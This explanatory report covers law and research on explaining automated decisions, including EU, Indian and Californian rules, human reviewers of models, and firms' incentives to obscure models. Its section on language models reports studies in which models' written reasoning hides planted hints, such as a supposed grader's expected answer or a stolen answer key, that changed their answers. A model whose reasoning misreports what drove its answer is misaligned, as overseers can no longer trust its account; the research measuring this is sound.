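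On 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, the EU Court of Justice interpreted the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. The company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell customers how far the result would have changed if their data had been different.

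The Court requires an explanation the customer can use, so publishing a neural network's weights would not satisfy it, though doing so might make a trading algorithm a white box in India. An American notice doesn't have to explain as much, since "share of credit limit in use" doesn't tell the applicant which way the factor counted or how much it mattered.

American law is broader in other ways. Its duty to give reasons covers refusals by loan officers, while this European right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. An American lender must also send the reasons, or offer to provide them, without being asked.

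Dun & Bradstreet had relied on trade secrecy. The Court held that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the customer's. National law can't give trade secrets priority in every case. This procedure deals well with undisclosed logic, because someone independent gets to see it. It helps less with an inscrutable model, which an authority may understand no better than the customer does.

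Following the Court's suggestion, the lender in the worked example could usefully tell the refused borrower that with 20% of the credit limit in use, the score would have been 70 and the loan approved. It could also truthfully say that one year in the job would have been enough. The Court didn't say which changes a company has to report, so a European lender has much the same choice of comparison as an American one.

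## What a licensed person's signature adds

When nobody can give the person affected a useful explanation, a law can still rely on a licensed or registered person, as India does with research analysts and American medical software law does with clinicians. A signature can screen out unqualified people, give victims someone to hold liable, make the signer check the work, and create a record of who approved it.

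A signature keeps some of its value even when the signer can't follow the system either. An engineer could responsibly sign for a bridge designed by an inscrutable model, because engineers can calculate the loads without knowing how the model arrived at the plans. An analyst has no similar calculation for checking a model's forecast of tomorrow's share prices before signing for it.

| Use of the signature | What remains if the signer can't follow the system |
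|---|---|
| Screening | It keeps out people with no training or a bad record, but the training may not cover this kind of system |
| Liability | Victims can still complain or sue, though the signer may not be able to pay |
| Checking | The signer can check only if there is another way to test the answer, such as examining the patient |
| Record | It shows who signed and when, but the reasons on file may have come from the system |

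### What India asks of a research analyst

Registration as a research analyst in India tests knowledge of companies and markets much more than knowledge of models. Since November 2025, a person with a degree in any subject can qualify with a certificate from the National Institute of Securities Markets (NISM), according to Taxmann's *SEBI Revises Minimum Qualification Requirements for Research Analysts* (2025). Previously, the degree had to be in finance or a related field. NISM's *Prerequisites for Becoming a SEBI Registered Research Analyst* lists company analysis, valuation and report writing among the exam topics. The renewal exam adds technical analysis, the study of patterns in past prices. An analyst with this training could judge a secret moving-average rule but might not know how to test a neural network.

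The 2025 change could help, because a computer scientist without a finance degree can now register. But a firm that sells black boxes doesn't have to employ one. The firm registers in its own name, and the analysts it employs must meet the qualification rules but don't register individually (SEBI, 2025). The firm therefore signs for the black box, and the engineers who built it apparently need no qualification unless they also work as analysts.

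SEBI (2026) collected many of the other rules in a master circular. Few of them depend on whether the analyst understands the product.

| Requirement | What it involves | Does it test understanding of a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit | ₹100,000 for up to 150 clients, rising to ₹1 million for more than 1,000 | No |
| Research report | A record of the data and analysis behind each research service | It could, if an inspector reads the report critically |
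| AI tools | Sole responsibility for services based on their output, and disclosure to clients of how far the analyst uses them | No |
| Supervision | A code of conduct, inspections and an annual audit | Only if an inspector asks about the model |

The deposit would not compensate many victims. A firm with 10,000 clients has to set aside only ₹100 for each, and the smallest deposit is less than the ₹151,000 that an analyst may charge one family for a year's research. Clients might recover more by suing. The threat of losing the registration, and with it the business, is probably a stronger reason for an analyst to be careful.

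The report on each trading algorithm comes closest to testing understanding. The general rule for research services gives some idea of what SEBI expects in it. For the moving-average rule, an analyst could state the rule and explain why it might make money. For a neural network, the analyst could describe the training data and past returns without being able to say why the network buys on a particular day. That description would still be useful because it would show whether anyone had tested the network on prices it hadn't seen. But the analyst would be vouching for the tests, which a statistician could do just as well without a securities licence.

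Under the rule on AI tools, an analyst who rents a model from another company can't shift liability to that company, however small a part the model plays. This gives the analyst a reason to choose suppliers carefully, but they may still lack the ability to do so.

### Do reviewers catch a model's mistakes?

Laws that rely on a reviewer usually assume that people who can see how a model works are more likely to notice when it is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online in the US. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with help from a model. Everyone with a model saw the same predictions, but only some saw the formula behind them, which added $350,000 for each bathroom.

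Seeing a short formula helped participants guess what the model would predict. It didn't make them follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments, where they would have done better, on average, by copying its answer. Participants then saw a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The formula added $1.05 million for the bathrooms alone, so the prediction was far too high.

In three of the four experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The last column of the table gives the size of this difference, in standard deviations, calculated from the reported test statistics. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

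| Experiment | People compared | How much less people corrected the price when they saw the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1: New York prices | 998 | 0.19 |
| 2: Prices scaled down to typical American levels | 598 | 0.34 |
| 3: People estimated every price before seeing the model | 802 | 0.01 (no significant difference) |
| 4: Two odd apartments, no warning | 397 | 0.37 and 0.35 |
| 4: The same apartments, with a warning that they were unusual | 403 | 0.00 and 0.16 (neither significant) |

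Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the odd layout. In their fourth experiment, a one-line warning removed most of the difference, which fits that explanation. The third experiment suggests that it could also help to make reviewers write down their own answer before they see the model's. A law could require this of signers without adding much work, and the record would then show whether they ever disagreed with the model.

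The participants were members of the public who earned at most $2.50 and had nothing at stake. The researchers benefited from the readable model in a way the participants didn't. They had read its formula and seen how heavily it weighted bathrooms, so they knew which apartments it would get wrong. A readable model may therefore help someone who studies it in advance more than someone who has to sign off case after case.

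Professionals can also be misled by a model's advice. In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 American hospital clinicians to diagnose written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy was 73% without help and fell to 62% with advice from a systematically biased model. The legislator behind a recent California law cited these figures as evidence that a human in the loop is "not a panacea", according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). Showing clinicians an explanation of the biased predictions raised accuracy by only about two percentage points, which could have been due to chance. Nobody's licence depended on the answers, so clinicians may be more careful with real patients, although they are also busier.

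Both studies are now dated, since they tested a simple formula and image classifiers. More recent research is mixed. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) reviews an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a heat map of what had influenced the prediction. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. The experiment measured accuracy across all the scans, so the heat maps might still have helped on the few that the model got wrong. The review rated only eight studies, about 16% of those it covered, as having a low risk of bias.

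The best evidence that explanations help comes from people with no medical training. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* (2025) studied how such people understood radiology reports. When both the reader's own answer and the AI's prediction were wrong, seeing the AI's explanation moved people towards the right answer. Perhaps they noticed the bad reasoning and reconsidered. If so, explanations help when the reader can recognise bad reasoning, which is more likely with a sentence about a report than with a coloured patch on a scan.

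Language models write fluent medical explanations, but researchers know less about how these affect the doctors who read them. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) points out that earlier studies mostly measured whether diagnoses were correct and neglected how the model's explanations influenced physicians. When a doctor working with a language model scores well, the model may just have been right, so the score doesn't show that the doctor would have caught a mistake.

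Hospitals could test whether their clinicians check a model's advice before signing off on it. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) describes a suitable method. In ten cases, the researchers kept the model's recommended insulin dose but shuffled the reasons for it, without telling the clinicians. If shuffled reasons raised clinicians' confidence as much as the real ones did, their signatures would be poor evidence that anyone had checked the advice.

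### Blame without control

A signer who can't catch mistakes may still take the blame for them. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, at the expense of the nearest human operator.

One of Elish's main examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the backup pumps. More than a third of the core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, although the plant's managers had put up with a clogging pipe for weeks and the designers had left the operators without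 the information they needed.

Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but objects that they got most of the blame. The evidence is mostly headlines and official reports, which are a better guide to whom the public blamed than to who paid damages or lost a licence. The argument also fits some signers better than others. A nurse may have to use whatever software the hospital bought, but an Indian analyst who sells a black box chose to sell it and can withdraw it, so making the analyst liable puts the blame on someone with real control.

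Supporters of signatures can reply that people who expect to be blamed will refuse to use bad tools. This is plausible, but it requires a signer who can recognise a bad tool and has the power to refuse it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues mention managers who held back black-box models because of arguments that such models were unfair. Zerodha, the Indian broker, declined to offer black-box strategies because, it said, it doesn't give tips. Neither example shows that liability was the reason. Better evidence would come from comparing which tools hospitals buy, and how often their staff override them, before and after a change in who is liable.

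Liability could also make signers more likely to follow a program's advice against their own judgment. Suppose a program advises a nurse to send a patient to intensive care, and the nurse thinks this is unnecessary. If the nurse follows the advice and it is wrong, the nurse can blame the program, but if the nurse overrides it and the patient dies, the hospital's records will show that the nurse ignored a warning. Capitol Weekly reports the complaint that health workers face a "double bind" when AI gets something wrong.

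The California Legislature tried to address this problem with *Assembly Bill No. 2575* (2026). As it stood in June, the bill would have stopped employers from punishing a worker solely for overriding a clinical program or for relying on it. It would also have limited what developers and hospitals could argue in court. If a program missed an infection and a nurse failed to override it, the developer could have argued that the nurse was partly at fault, but not that the nurse's failure ended the developer's own liability.

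An earlier version of the bill went further by requiring employers to give staff a written notice about the software, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026). By June, the bill would have made staff ask for most of that information, and it no longer required hospitals to tell them they could override the output.

The nurses' union that sponsored the bill wanted to prevent companies from using workers as scapegoats (National Nurses United, 2026). The California Hospital Association objected in its *Bill Tracker* that a hospital could not have disciplined a worker even if an override had harmed a patient. The bill's author, Liz Ortega, answered that workers would still have had to meet the standard of care. The June text supports Ortega, because it protected workers only from punishment based solely on the override and kept their professional duties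 in place. In a letter against the bill, the Association and its allies argued that existing safeguards were enough because clinicians already "retain full oversight and responsibility". That is little reassurance if Elish is right that people carry the responsibility without having much control.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) reports that he objected to making the state's Labor Commissioner rule on clinical standards, which are outside that office's expertise. He didn't mention the limit on developers' defences in his veto message, so it's unclear whether he would have accepted it in a separate bill.

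### A clinician's decision, however simple the software

California already requires a person to make some decisions, whether or not the software is opaque. Under *California SB 1120* (2024), a health insurer's software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the specific clinical issues, may do so, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances.

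The law applies to any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so an insurer can't avoid it by replacing a neural network with a points table. The ban doesn't stop software from approving care. That makes sense for protecting patients, who lose more from a wrongful refusal than from a treatment the insurer didn't have to pay for.

Here the signer has a good chance of catching mistakes without understanding the software. A cardiologist can read a heart patient's file and decide whether the patient needs the operation, whatever the program recommended. The required competence matches the task of judging the patient's case, whereas an Indian analyst's qualification is unrelated to neural networks.

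The law also creates a useful record. The patient must receive the clinical reasons in writing, and the treating doctor must receive the responsible professional's name and direct telephone number. A well-informed doctor who calls may quickly find out if the reviewer only repeated the program's recommendation. State officials can also inspect the software.

But the law sets no minimum time for a review. Insurers must decide most requests made before or during treatment within five business days and urgent ones within 72 hours, but a doctor could still sign 400 refusals in an eight-hour day, which would leave 72 seconds for each. An employer can also pressure reviewers to agree with the software, as managers did with nH Predict's forecasts of rehabilitation stays. The names on the refusals would at least let an inspector find the doctor who signed 400 in a day and ask how often that doctor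 disagreed with the software.

A broader California law, AB 1979, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*. Hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices will have to take reasonable steps to ensure that licensed staff keep their independent professional judgment when AI informs a patient's care. They also may not let AI independently perform clinical work that requires a licence. Both duties apply whether or not anyone can understand how the model reaches its output. "Reasonable steps" could include asking staff for their own assessment before they see the AI's output, but a hospital might also try to comply just by adding a line to its staff handbook.

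Newsom vetoed a stricter bill on mental health care, SB 903, which would have let software score a questionnaire but required a professional to interpret the result. Nonalgorithmic reports that he thought the restrictions too broad, partly because they required direct approval of routine screening results. If a clinic screened 300 people a week and a clinician spent two minutes approving each result, the approvals would take ten hours each week, much of it spent on people who turned out to be well.

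## Whether a regulator can tell a true explanation from a plausible one

Before a law can impose requirements only on opaque systems, officials need a way to decide which systems are opaque. They could consider the type of model, its size, whether people can predict its output, or whether changing the factor cited in an explanation changes the output. Each test passes some systems that only seem understandable and fails some that people can follow.

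### Four tests and their mistakes

| Test | A system it wrongly passes | A system it wrongly fails |
|---|---|---|
| Type: accept only linear models, rule lists and decision trees | A linear model with 4,000 engineered inputs | A neural network with two inputs, whose outputs all fit on one printed chart |
| Size: accept at most nine inputs | A three-line formula in which one line is a secret score bought from another company | The additive credit model built for FICO's data, which has 23 features |
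| Prediction: people must guess the output | A fraud filter that approves 98% of payments and refuses the rest for reasons nobody can follow | A drug-dosing formula with a logarithm in it, if the people guessing aren't pharmacists |
| Changing the stated reason | 500 boosted trees with one accurate reason attached | A readable scorecard, when an applicant has two separate reasons for refusal |

A list of accepted model types is the easiest test to apply, because an official doesn't have to run anything. But Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argues that linear models, rule lists and decision trees aren't inherently interpretable, and that a very large one can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Such models are even harder to understand when their inputs are quantities the developer calculates from raw data, such as the logarithm of a borrower's balance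 divided by the months since their last application. If a model used 4,000 such inputs, an applicant could see every weight and still not know why the lender refused the loan. Even a single weight can be misleading. In Lipton's example, a model of flu risk might give vaccination a positive or a negative weight, depending on whether the model also includes old age and infancy.

A size limit would catch the model with 4,000 inputs. Rudin notes that people can handle about seven items at once, give or take two, which suggests a limit of nine. But it isn't obvious what to count. A decision tree with 12 levels can contain 4,095 yes-or-no questions, but it uses only 12 of them for each applicant. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) counts the operations a person needs to work out one output, and sets the upper limit at the number where people can no longer manage.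 This is better founded than a fixed number of inputs. It would still pass the formula with the bought-in score, because anyone can multiply the score by a weight without knowing how the score was calculated.

Officials could instead test people directly by asking them to work out a model's output or say how a small change to the input would alter it. In the 2019 study, people did this better with decision trees and logistic regression than with neural networks, so the test ranks models roughly as hoped. But *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) found that LIME's explanations also helped people predict a model's output on tabular data, so an inscrutable model might pass with help from a post-hoc explanation. People can also predict well from a false theory. Someone who believes that a reoffending model uses race may guess many of its scores correctly even if the model uses only age and criminal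 history, because both correlate with race.

The fraud filter shows why raw accuracy is a poor score, since anyone who always guesses "approved" is right 98% of the time. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure how much of the possible improvement an explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it).

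If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 84%, the gain is 20%, because accuracy rose by 4 of the 20 percentage points it could have risen. For the fraud filter, the gain is zero unless the explanation helps people spot the refusals.

An official can test an explanation against the model's behaviour, rather than people's impressions of it, by changing the stated reason and rerunning the model. The official has to look at the score as well as the decision, because changing one true reason can raise the score without reversing a refusal. Suppose an applicant has three years in the job, two missed payments and 90% of the credit limit in use, and scores 15 on the invented scorecard, which approves anyone with 60 points. A clean payment record would raise the score to 55, and low credit use would raise it to 45, so neither change alone would lead to approval.

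The test's larger limitation is that it checks only the lender's stated reason, not the model itself. The model with 500 boosted trees passes whenever the lender names a factor that mattered. An official can use the test to show that a refusal notice is accurate, but not to decide which legal category the model belongs in.

For models that use tabular data, a combination of three requirements would probably be enough. The developer would disclose every input, each input would have to mean something to the intended user, and a sample of those users would be asked to predict the effects of particular changes, including changes to refused cases. This would catch all the wrongly passed systems in the table except perhaps the boosted trees, which might pass if their explanations were good enough. The regulator would still have to choose the users and the pass mark.

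### Why explanation methods disagree

Post-hoc explanation methods can give different reasons for the same decision even when each works as designed. Suppose a model gives applicants 40 points for an income of at least $20,000, plus half a point for each percent of their credit limit they leave unused. The lender approves applicants who score at least 50 points. An applicant who earns $15,000 and uses half of the limit scores 25, so the lender refuses the application.

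One method, roughly like LIME, makes small changes to the applicant's file. Another, like SHAP, compares the file with other people's, in this case that of a typical borrower who earns $30,000, uses 40% of the limit and scores 70.

| Method | Effect of income | Effect of credit use | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small change: $1,000 more income, or one percentage point less credit use | 0 points | 0.5 points | Credit use |
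| Comparison with the typical borrower | 40 points | 5 points | Income |

Both answers are correct. Earning slightly more wouldn't help this applicant, but low income accounts for most of the gap between the applicant and the typical borrower. Both facts are clear from the model's two rules, but to someone who has only the two explanations, they seem to contradict each other, and that person can't tell whether one of the methods has failed.

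For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American companies. Of these, 21 had often encountered conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

The researchers then applied six methods to models trained on four data sets. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data with only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. Disagreement was generally stronger on a credit data set with 20 features, and at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression. But on photographs, LIME and a version of SHAP mostly picked out the same regions.

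Krishna and colleagues also showed conflicting explanations to 25 researchers and engineers and asked which they would rely on. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or publication date, and another third were essentially that one explanation fitted their intuition better. Of the 14 participants who had met such conflicts at work, 12 used a personal rule of thumb or had no way to settle them. The samples are small, but the reliance on intuition is worrying because people who judge this way tend to choose the plausible explanation whether or not it is true.

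*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of disagreement between explanation methods as something developers can adjust when they train a model, so a regulator shouldn't take agreement alone as proof that an explanation is faithful.

### When the explainer has an interest in the answer

A developer looking for a bug wants the most informative explanation available, but a bank explaining a refusal to a customer who might sue does not. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue that post-hoc explanations are useful to the developer but settle very little between the bank and its customer.

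Their main reason is that a complicated model usually has no single true reason for a decision, so there is nothing definite to check the bank's explanation against. In a standard data set of German borrowers, they found more than 100 different sets of changes that would have reversed the decision for each person. Since all of them are true, a bank that has to report one can choose whichever suits it. A company can also deliberately make an explanation misleading.

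Explanations can even look sensible when the model has learned nothing. On a breast cancer data set, Bordt and colleagues compared a classifier that was 96% accurate with the same classifier trained on random labels, and found the two models' SHAP explanations hard to tell apart.

A readable scorecard also leaves the lender some choice about which reasons to give, but far less than an opaque model does. Bordt and colleagues expect interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, although they knew of no research that had tested this.

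### What language models leave out

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text looks like the explanation a regulator would want. Researchers often test whether it reflects what led to the answer by planting a hint. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) put 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 models with public weights, first without a hint and then with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint claimed that a Stanford professor favoured that answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, Young counted the hint as the cause, and another language model judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint.

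In 10,276 such switches, the reasoning left out the hint 30% of the time. The rate ranged from 10% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale to 60% for Seed-1.6-Flash, and a model's size said little about it. The kind of hint mattered a lot:

| Hint | Share of reasoning that left it out |
|---|---|
| The model had supposedly chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 64.5% |
| A professor supposedly favoured it | 46.1% |
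| Hidden data in the question marked it as correct | 30.1% |
| The automatic grader supposedly expected it | 22.3% |
| Someone had supposedly taken it from a stolen answer key | 20.6% |

Some of the switches may have happened by chance. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model can give different outputs for identical inputs, and that researchers shouldn't treat a single run as definitive. Young ran each version once, with settings that reduce this randomness but may not remove it.

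The rates also depend on how the test is designed and judged. In an earlier 2025 test by Yanda Chen and colleagues, which Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint 39% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25%. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 75%, perhaps because the hints were more explicit. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) applied three judging methods to Young's 10,276 cases and got overall rates of 70%, 74% and 83%. If a law required a rate of 90%, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale would fail by a tenth of a point under the strictest method and pass comfortably under the other two.

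People who see only the final answer learn much less. In 55% of the 10,506 cases in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. A clinician or borrower would normally get only the answer, so a regulator would have to ask for the reasoning.

Unfaithful explanations are rarer without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak et al., 2025) tested models on 4,834 pairs of reversed questions, such as whether an Indian river is south of an Argentine salt flat and whether the salt flat is south of the river. Gemini 2.5 Flash often answered no to both, justifying one answer by comparing hemispheres and the other by arguing that "south of" means little between continents. Such contradictions affected between 0.04% and 13% of pairs, depending on the model. The test can't detect an influence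 that produces no contradiction, so these rates probably underestimate unfaithful reasoning overall. However, some contradictions may arise only because the reworded question led the model to recall different facts.

A correct answer doesn't show that the reasoning is sound. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) tested whether DeepSeek-V4-Pro could tell which statements followed from long chains of rules. The model correctly rejected 91 statements, but it identified the missing fact in its reasoning in only 11% of those cases. It also wrongly rejected 97 of the 100 statements that did follow, so it was probably rejecting statements out of habit. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) tested other models and found no consistent link between unfaithful reasoning and wrong answers, so an accuracy test won't reliably reveal unfaithful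 reasoning.

Even honest reasoning may not show which steps mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, restarted small models 50 times from each step of their reasoning and recorded how often they reached the same final answer. In one geometry problem, a sentence about checking for an error raised the chance of reaching that answer from 52% to 94%, while a nearly identical sentence left it unchanged. Other language models, reading only the text, were poor at picking out the steps that mattered.

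In another test by Du and colleagues, at least one reasoning step clearly affected the model's answer in 58% of responses. This fell to 15% when the researchers added a cue suggesting the answer. In most of the cued responses, then, the answer was in effect fixed before the model wrote the reasoning.

### What an examiner with the model can check

An examiner who can run the model has better evidence than anyone's explanation of it. Bordt and colleagues go further and call explanations redundant in that case, because the examiner can test directly for discrimination or other bad behaviour. They are right about harms to groups, but a refused borrower still needs a reason, and an explanation can help the examiner decide what to test.

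Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) show in *Would this change your answer?* that such testing has become cheap. A complete investigation, in which another AI model runs 5 to 15 experiments, costs about $1–2. In one example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of numbers that a short piece of code would produce, and the proposed explanation was that the names "max" and "min" had misled it. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b" and reran the request 30 times, the error fell from 26 of 30 responses to one. Repeating each run deals with most of the randomness that undermines single tests. The researchers still don't treat the resulting explanations as ground truth, since many probably miss part of the cause.

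The same kind of test gives the best reason not to dismiss models' explanations of themselves. Mayne and colleagues asked 18 models to make predictions, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and to explain their answers. Other models then predicted what each model would say about a similar case. Their predictions improved by 11% to 37% of the maximum possible when they saw the explanation, so the explanations contained information about how the models decide.

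But 5–15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. GPT-5.2, for example, chose to let a car run into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers reran the case with the men and the women swapped, it chose to swerve into the men. No one could have found this inconsistency by reading the explanation alone.

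Researchers would also like to verify explanations by looking inside the model, but the 2026 results are less encouraging. Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools that translate a model's internal activity into words or labelled features. None helped another AI model predict whether a given edit to the input would change the behaviour. The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier studies, where researchers trained an unusual behaviour into a model and asked others to find it. Natural behaviours seem harder because the tools usually picked up both the cause and the behaviour but did not show that they were connected. The test covered only behaviours that an edit to the input could explain, and only tools that read activity without altering it, so other methods may do better.

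Orgad, Barez and colleagues write in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) that interpretability research lacks agreed standards and that most of its methods need access to a model's weights. A regulator could demand the weights, but it would have no accepted standard for judging the results.

| Claim about a model | Can an examiner with the model verify it now? |
|---|---|
| This fact affected this decision | Usually, by changing it and rerunning the model |
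| The model approves men and women at similar rates | Yes, with suitable data |
| This was the main reason | Only if the law says what to compare the case with |
| Nothing else affected the decision | No, except for a model simple enough to read |
| The model didn't behave differently because it detected a test | Not reliably, because no simple edit isolates this |

Regulators could start checking explanations now by rerunning programs on altered records. If the developer of the mammogram program in the FDA's guidance named breast density and family history as the key variables, the agency or an outside laboratory could change both in a few hundred test records, separately and together, and count how often the advice changed. This would expose an explanation that named variables the program didn't use, but not one that left out an important variable.

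## How firms respond when opacity costs more

If a firm's system falls into a stricter category because it is opaque, the firm can rebuild it so that people can follow how it works, make it look understandable without revealing what drives the output, or keep it as it is and accept the stricter rules. A firm that cares only about money will pick the cheapest option.

Let *r* be the cost of making the system interpretable, including any lost accuracy. Superficial legibility costs *c* to produce, plus the probability *p* that the regulator detects it times the penalty *F*. Staying opaque costs *s*, the price of the stricter category. The firm chooses interpretability only if

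*r* < *c* + *pF* and *r* < *s*.

If, for illustration, *r* = 6, *c* = 1, *F* = 20 and *s* = 10, superficial legibility costs 1 + 20*p*, which is less than the 6 that interpretability costs until *p* reaches 0.25. If *s* is 4 instead, staying opaque is always cheaper than interpretability, so the firm never chooses interpretability.

| Chance of detection | Cost of superficial legibility | Cheapest choice if *s* = 4 | Cheapest choice if *s* = 10 |
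|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | Superficial legibility | Superficial legibility |
| 20% | 5 | Stay opaque | Superficial legibility |
| 30% | 7 | Stay opaque | Interpretable system |

In the middle row, where the chance of detection is 20%, raising *s* from 4 to 10 turns an openly opaque firm into one that fakes interpretability. This should worry supporters of an opacity trigger. Raising *s* to 100 would change nothing in the last column. Once the stricter category costs more than interpretability, the regulator can improve the outcome only by catching more fakes, punishing them harder or making interpretability cheaper. With a penalty of 50, for example, a 10% chance of detection would make the firm indifferent between faking interpretability and providing it.

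The calculation also assumes that superficial legibility breaks the law. If a rule calls only for better documents and a list of key variables, as the FDA's guidance mostly does, a firm that supplies them has complied and faces no penalty. Interpretability would then have to cost less than 1 for the firm to choose it.

A firm's size also affects its response, because the costs of compliance and of switching models grow at different rates. Suppose that each year the stricter category costs any lender $200,000 in registration and reports, while an interpretable model causes extra defaults worth 0.1% of its loans. A lender with $50 million of loans would switch, because the extra defaults would cost it only $50,000. A lender with $5 billion would lose $5 million by switching, so it would pay the $200,000 and keep its opaque model. A fixed charge for opacity could therefore lead small firms to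 change their models while the large firms, whose models affect the most people, keep theirs, unless the duties grow with the number of customers.

### Firms that fear the auditor

So far the chance of detection has been fixed. But a regulator may find faults more easily in an interpretable system, which gives a firm a reason to stay opaque. *Algorithmic Explainability and Obfuscation under Regulatory Audits* (Lambin and Raizonville, 2022) presents an economic model of this problem.

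In their model, a firm chooses how explainable its algorithm is, *x*, and how hard it works to comply with the law. That effort gives it a probability *q* of avoiding misconduct. A regulator audits the firm with probability *m*. The firm's expected cost is

*C*(*x*) + Ψ(*x*, *q*) + (1 − *q*) · *m* · η(*x*) · *F*.

*C*(*x*) is the cost of making the algorithm more or less explainable than it naturally is. Ψ is the cost of compliance, which falls as explainability rises because the firm's own staff can find problems more easily. The last term is the expected fine, where η(*x*) is the chance that an audit detects misconduct that has occurred. Explainability may raise that chance.

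Suppose a firm has a 20% chance of misconduct, a 50% chance of an audit and a possible fine of 20. If a clearer algorithm raises the auditor's success rate from 30% to 60%, the expected fine doubles from 0.6 to 1.2. The firm still gains if clarity saves it 1 on internal checks and the redesign costs less than 0.4. If clarity saves only 0.4, the firm does better by staying opaque, and may even pay to make its algorithm harder to follow.

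Lambin and Raizonville show that, in general, firms invest in explainability when it helps their own compliance a lot and the auditor only a little, and they obfuscate when the reverse is true. If the regulator can't detect any misconduct in the algorithm as it stands, firms invest in neither explainability nor compliance.

If firms must disclose how explainable their algorithms are, a regulator may reasonably take explainability as a sign of compliance and audit firms with explainable algorithms less, which rewards them. It may also audit them more, because those audits are more likely to succeed. Lambin and Raizonville call this extra auditing "regulatory opportunism" and suggest that the regulator should commit to avoiding it. A rule that puts opaque systems in a stricter legal category could serve as such a commitment, since it promises lighter duties for systems people can understand.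 That promise would mean less if inspectors then spent most of their time on those systems.

In the model, however, firms cannot pass off an opaque algorithm as a clear one, because the regulator sees the true level of explainability when they disclose it. Lambin and Raizonville also discuss a minimum standard for explainability, but admit that the regulator would first have to define and measure explainability. They mention making firms prove their innocence only as an extension. The European Union's product liability directive does something similar for injuries from complex products.

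### Credit models in which each factor pushes one way

The clearest examples of firms changing the model itself come from credit. Lenders and credit-scoring companies have built models in which each chosen factor can move the score in only one direction. For example, more missed payments can raise the predicted risk or leave it unchanged, but never lower it.

Boosted-tree software can enforce this as it builds each tree. If a split would give people with more missed payments a lower predicted risk than people with fewer, the software rejects it. The software also limits the values further down each branch so that later splits can't reverse the order. Since no tree lowers the predicted risk as missed payments increase, the sum of the trees doesn't either.

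This would fix one problem with the refusal notice in the earlier example, where a longer time in the job counted against an applicant with a missed payment. If time in the job could only raise the score, a notice that gave it as a reason could only mean that it was too short. But the size of each factor's effect could still depend on the others, so the lender would have some choice about which reason to call the main one. The constrained model is an improvement on an unconstrained one, but it is still inscrutable, because nobody can follow 500 trees even if they all satisfy the constraint.

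In 2018, the credit bureau Equifax launched NeuroDecision, a neural network with such constraints. When announcing it, Equifax (2018) said that the main difficulty with neural networks had been explaining the basis for an outcome, which it called "a necessary regulatory requirement". Although Equifax was describing its own product, this is good evidence that the law influenced the design. American law requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, and this duty seems to have led to a less opaque product even though the law never mentions opacity.

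The effect of these constraints on accuracy is easier to establish, because a researcher with no product to sell has measured it. In *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, Koklev (2025) used five public data sets and three software libraries to compare boosted trees with and without the constraints. Both versions had the same training data, test data and range of settings. The table gives the average change across the libraries. AUC again measures how well a model ranks borrowers, and squared error measures how far its predicted probabilities are from the actual outcomes.

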